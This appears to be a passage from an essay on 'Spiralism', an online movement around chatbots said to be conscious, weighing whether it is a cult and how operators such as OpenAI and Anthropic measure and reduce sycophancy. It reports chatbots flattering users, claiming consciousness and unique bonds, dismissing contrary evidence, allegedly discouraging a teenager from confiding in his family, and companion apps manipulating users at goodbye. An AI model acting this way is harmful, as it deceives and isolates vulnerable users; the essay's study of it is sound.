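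Estimates of its size vary. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez wrote that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that she later counted about 10,000 for 2025. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement.

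The similar themes have several possible explanations. Most of the users were talking to the same model, which would tend to take similar conversations in similar directions. They also copied one another's seeds, and Lopez found that about half of those she tried worked even on GPT-5. She thinks many cases began independently, because some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. But those users could have picked up phrases on Reddit without remembering having read them.

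Lopez compares the chatbot characters to parasites, which spread by using their hosts, and takes seriously the idea that the characters have aims of their own. One commenter offered a simpler explanation: people who believe a conscious being is in trouble will try to help it, so their posts need no more explanation than a Christian's missionary work. This seems to explain most users' motives better and, unlike the old idea of brainwashing, doesn't treat them as helpless. It doesn't explain why the users believed the chatbot was conscious, but one reason may be that the chatbots in the Stanford logs repeatedly said they were.

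Lopez herself says psychosis was the exception and many cases seemed fairly benign. One commenter described an episode from April to late June 2025 with grandiose delusions and little appetite. Another replied, calling these textbook symptoms of mania and urging the first to see a psychologist.

### Whether Spiralism is a cult

The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* calls Spiralism's followers a cult-like community. It quotes Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI, who says the chatbot first convinces a user that it is conscious and makes them "feel very special" for discovering this. Followers also have a private vocabulary, a mission and a duty to recruit others.

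spzh.life's *New "religion" centered on faith in AI emerging in the world*, which draws on a Rolling Stone investigation, reports that some specialists see parallels with cults but stress that Spiralism has no leader, hierarchy or physical dependency. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* mentions a possible exception, a self-styled guru who promotes his own customised model. The same article says that about half the users Lopez followed seem to have become inactive, which would be unusual if leaving were difficult.

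Spiralism as a whole is too easy to leave to count as a high-control group. It is closer to the loose spaces that Newcombe and colleagues call an online cultic milieu. But a single user's relationship with a chatbot may have some features of a high-control group, even if the user has never heard of Spiralism.

| Feature | In a high-control group | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Lavish praise, often followed by condemnation | Praise observed, in most messages in the Stanford logs; the condemnation not reported |
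| Special mission | Members alone can save or enlighten others | Observed: talk of historic discoveries, and requests to spread seeds |
| Isolation | Rules or pressure against outside contact | Partly observed: claims to understand the user as nobody else does; no enforced rule |
| Punished doubt | Shaming, informing on members, expulsion | Dismissal of contrary evidence observed; punishment not observed |
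| Cost of leaving | Loss of family, money, work or home | Grief observed; no penalty imposed by the chatbot |

Isolation is the hardest to judge. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot repeatedly claimed a unique connection with 17 of the 19 users. The Raine family claims that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them. If a court accepts this, the chatbot's behavior would be much closer to what recruiters do. Yet a chatbot cannot take away someone's phone or tell their relatives to shun them. A user may become just as isolated by staying up all night with it, but they can still leave.

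Chatbots often respond to doubt in the opposite way from a high-control group. Dohnány and colleagues note that they tend to back down too readily when challenged, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can instruct it to change or start again, which no guru would allow. But in one of the Stanford cases, a user brought the chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it was not conscious. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others had tried to suppress. This is close to how high-control groups teach members to distrust critics.

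Leaving a chatbot is usually easy in practice but sometimes painful. Many users grieved for GPT-4o as they would for a friend or lover. Companion apps may deliberately make leaving harder. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that some use emotional manipulation when people try to say goodbye. People in the Stanford study lost relationships and careers by acting on their beliefs, not as a penalty for giving those beliefs up.

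The comparison is therefore useful for the early stages of involvement, when mainly praise and a sense of destiny draw people in, but misleading for the later ones. A former member of a high-control group may need somewhere to live and help to see her children, while someone coming out of a delusional conversation may need sleep, medical care and a friend who can listen without mocking. The comparison also implies that the chatbot has a leader's motives, which it may not have. Its developer does have a commercial interest in regular use, although companies often say they do not train models to maximise the time people spend on them.

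### When the operator's product wrote the words

Most platform moderation tools separate people who write harmful things from people who might read them. Such tools would have done little to help Allan Brooks. His first question to the chatbot was about pi, so a filter on his messages would have found nothing wrong, and closing his account would not have changed the model.

Checking the chatbot's replies one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. A moderator would have no reason to block "You're on the right track", but the danger comes from hearing it several hundred times about a theory that is wrong. Dohnány and colleagues argue that existing filters catch mainly overt harm, such as open talk of suicide, and miss beliefs that strengthen gradually. They add that developers often test models in short conversations, whereas the dangerous ones can last for days.

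The operator therefore has to change the product. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. In October it reported that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That month it also announced retraining that aimed, among other things, to stop GPT-5 from affirming beliefs with no basis in reality. Clinicians found that the new version gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations.

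Anthropic published similar measurements in December 2025. It had one model play the user over many turns and another grade the conversation. Its newer models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. In a harder test, the newer models took over real conversations that had already gone wrong with older models, and corrected course only 10 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A model that avoids starting a spiral may therefore still continue one, which is a particular concern when it remembers earlier chats.

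Current models are far more capable, but that doesn't automatically make them less agreeable. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, though they had too few GPT-5 conversations to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. Like the tests of crisis replies, these tests measure the model's behavior rather than its effect on the user. A developer could measure that effect by asking consenting users how sure they are of an idea before and after a long conversation, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did.

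Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) suggests that developers test new models for this tendency and add filters that flag worrying conversations. It acknowledges that privacy could be an obstacle, but accuracy is one too. In the check of all 28 codes, human raters accepted only about three in five of the language model's labels, and those messages came from people already known to have been harmed. Among ordinary users, a much larger share of flags would be wrong, so a flag should only prompt the model to be more sceptical or to suggest a break.

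Moore and colleagues go further and recommend that general-purpose chatbots never claim feelings or express attachment to a user. This would remove two of the most common elements in the conversations they studied. It would also restrict people who enjoy writing love stories with a chatbot and know that the stories are fiction. The researchers answer that one of their participants began by writing fiction and ended up believing that a character was real. One case is weak grounds for banning romantic fiction, but it does justify having the model step out of a story when a user seems to have stopped treating it as fiction.
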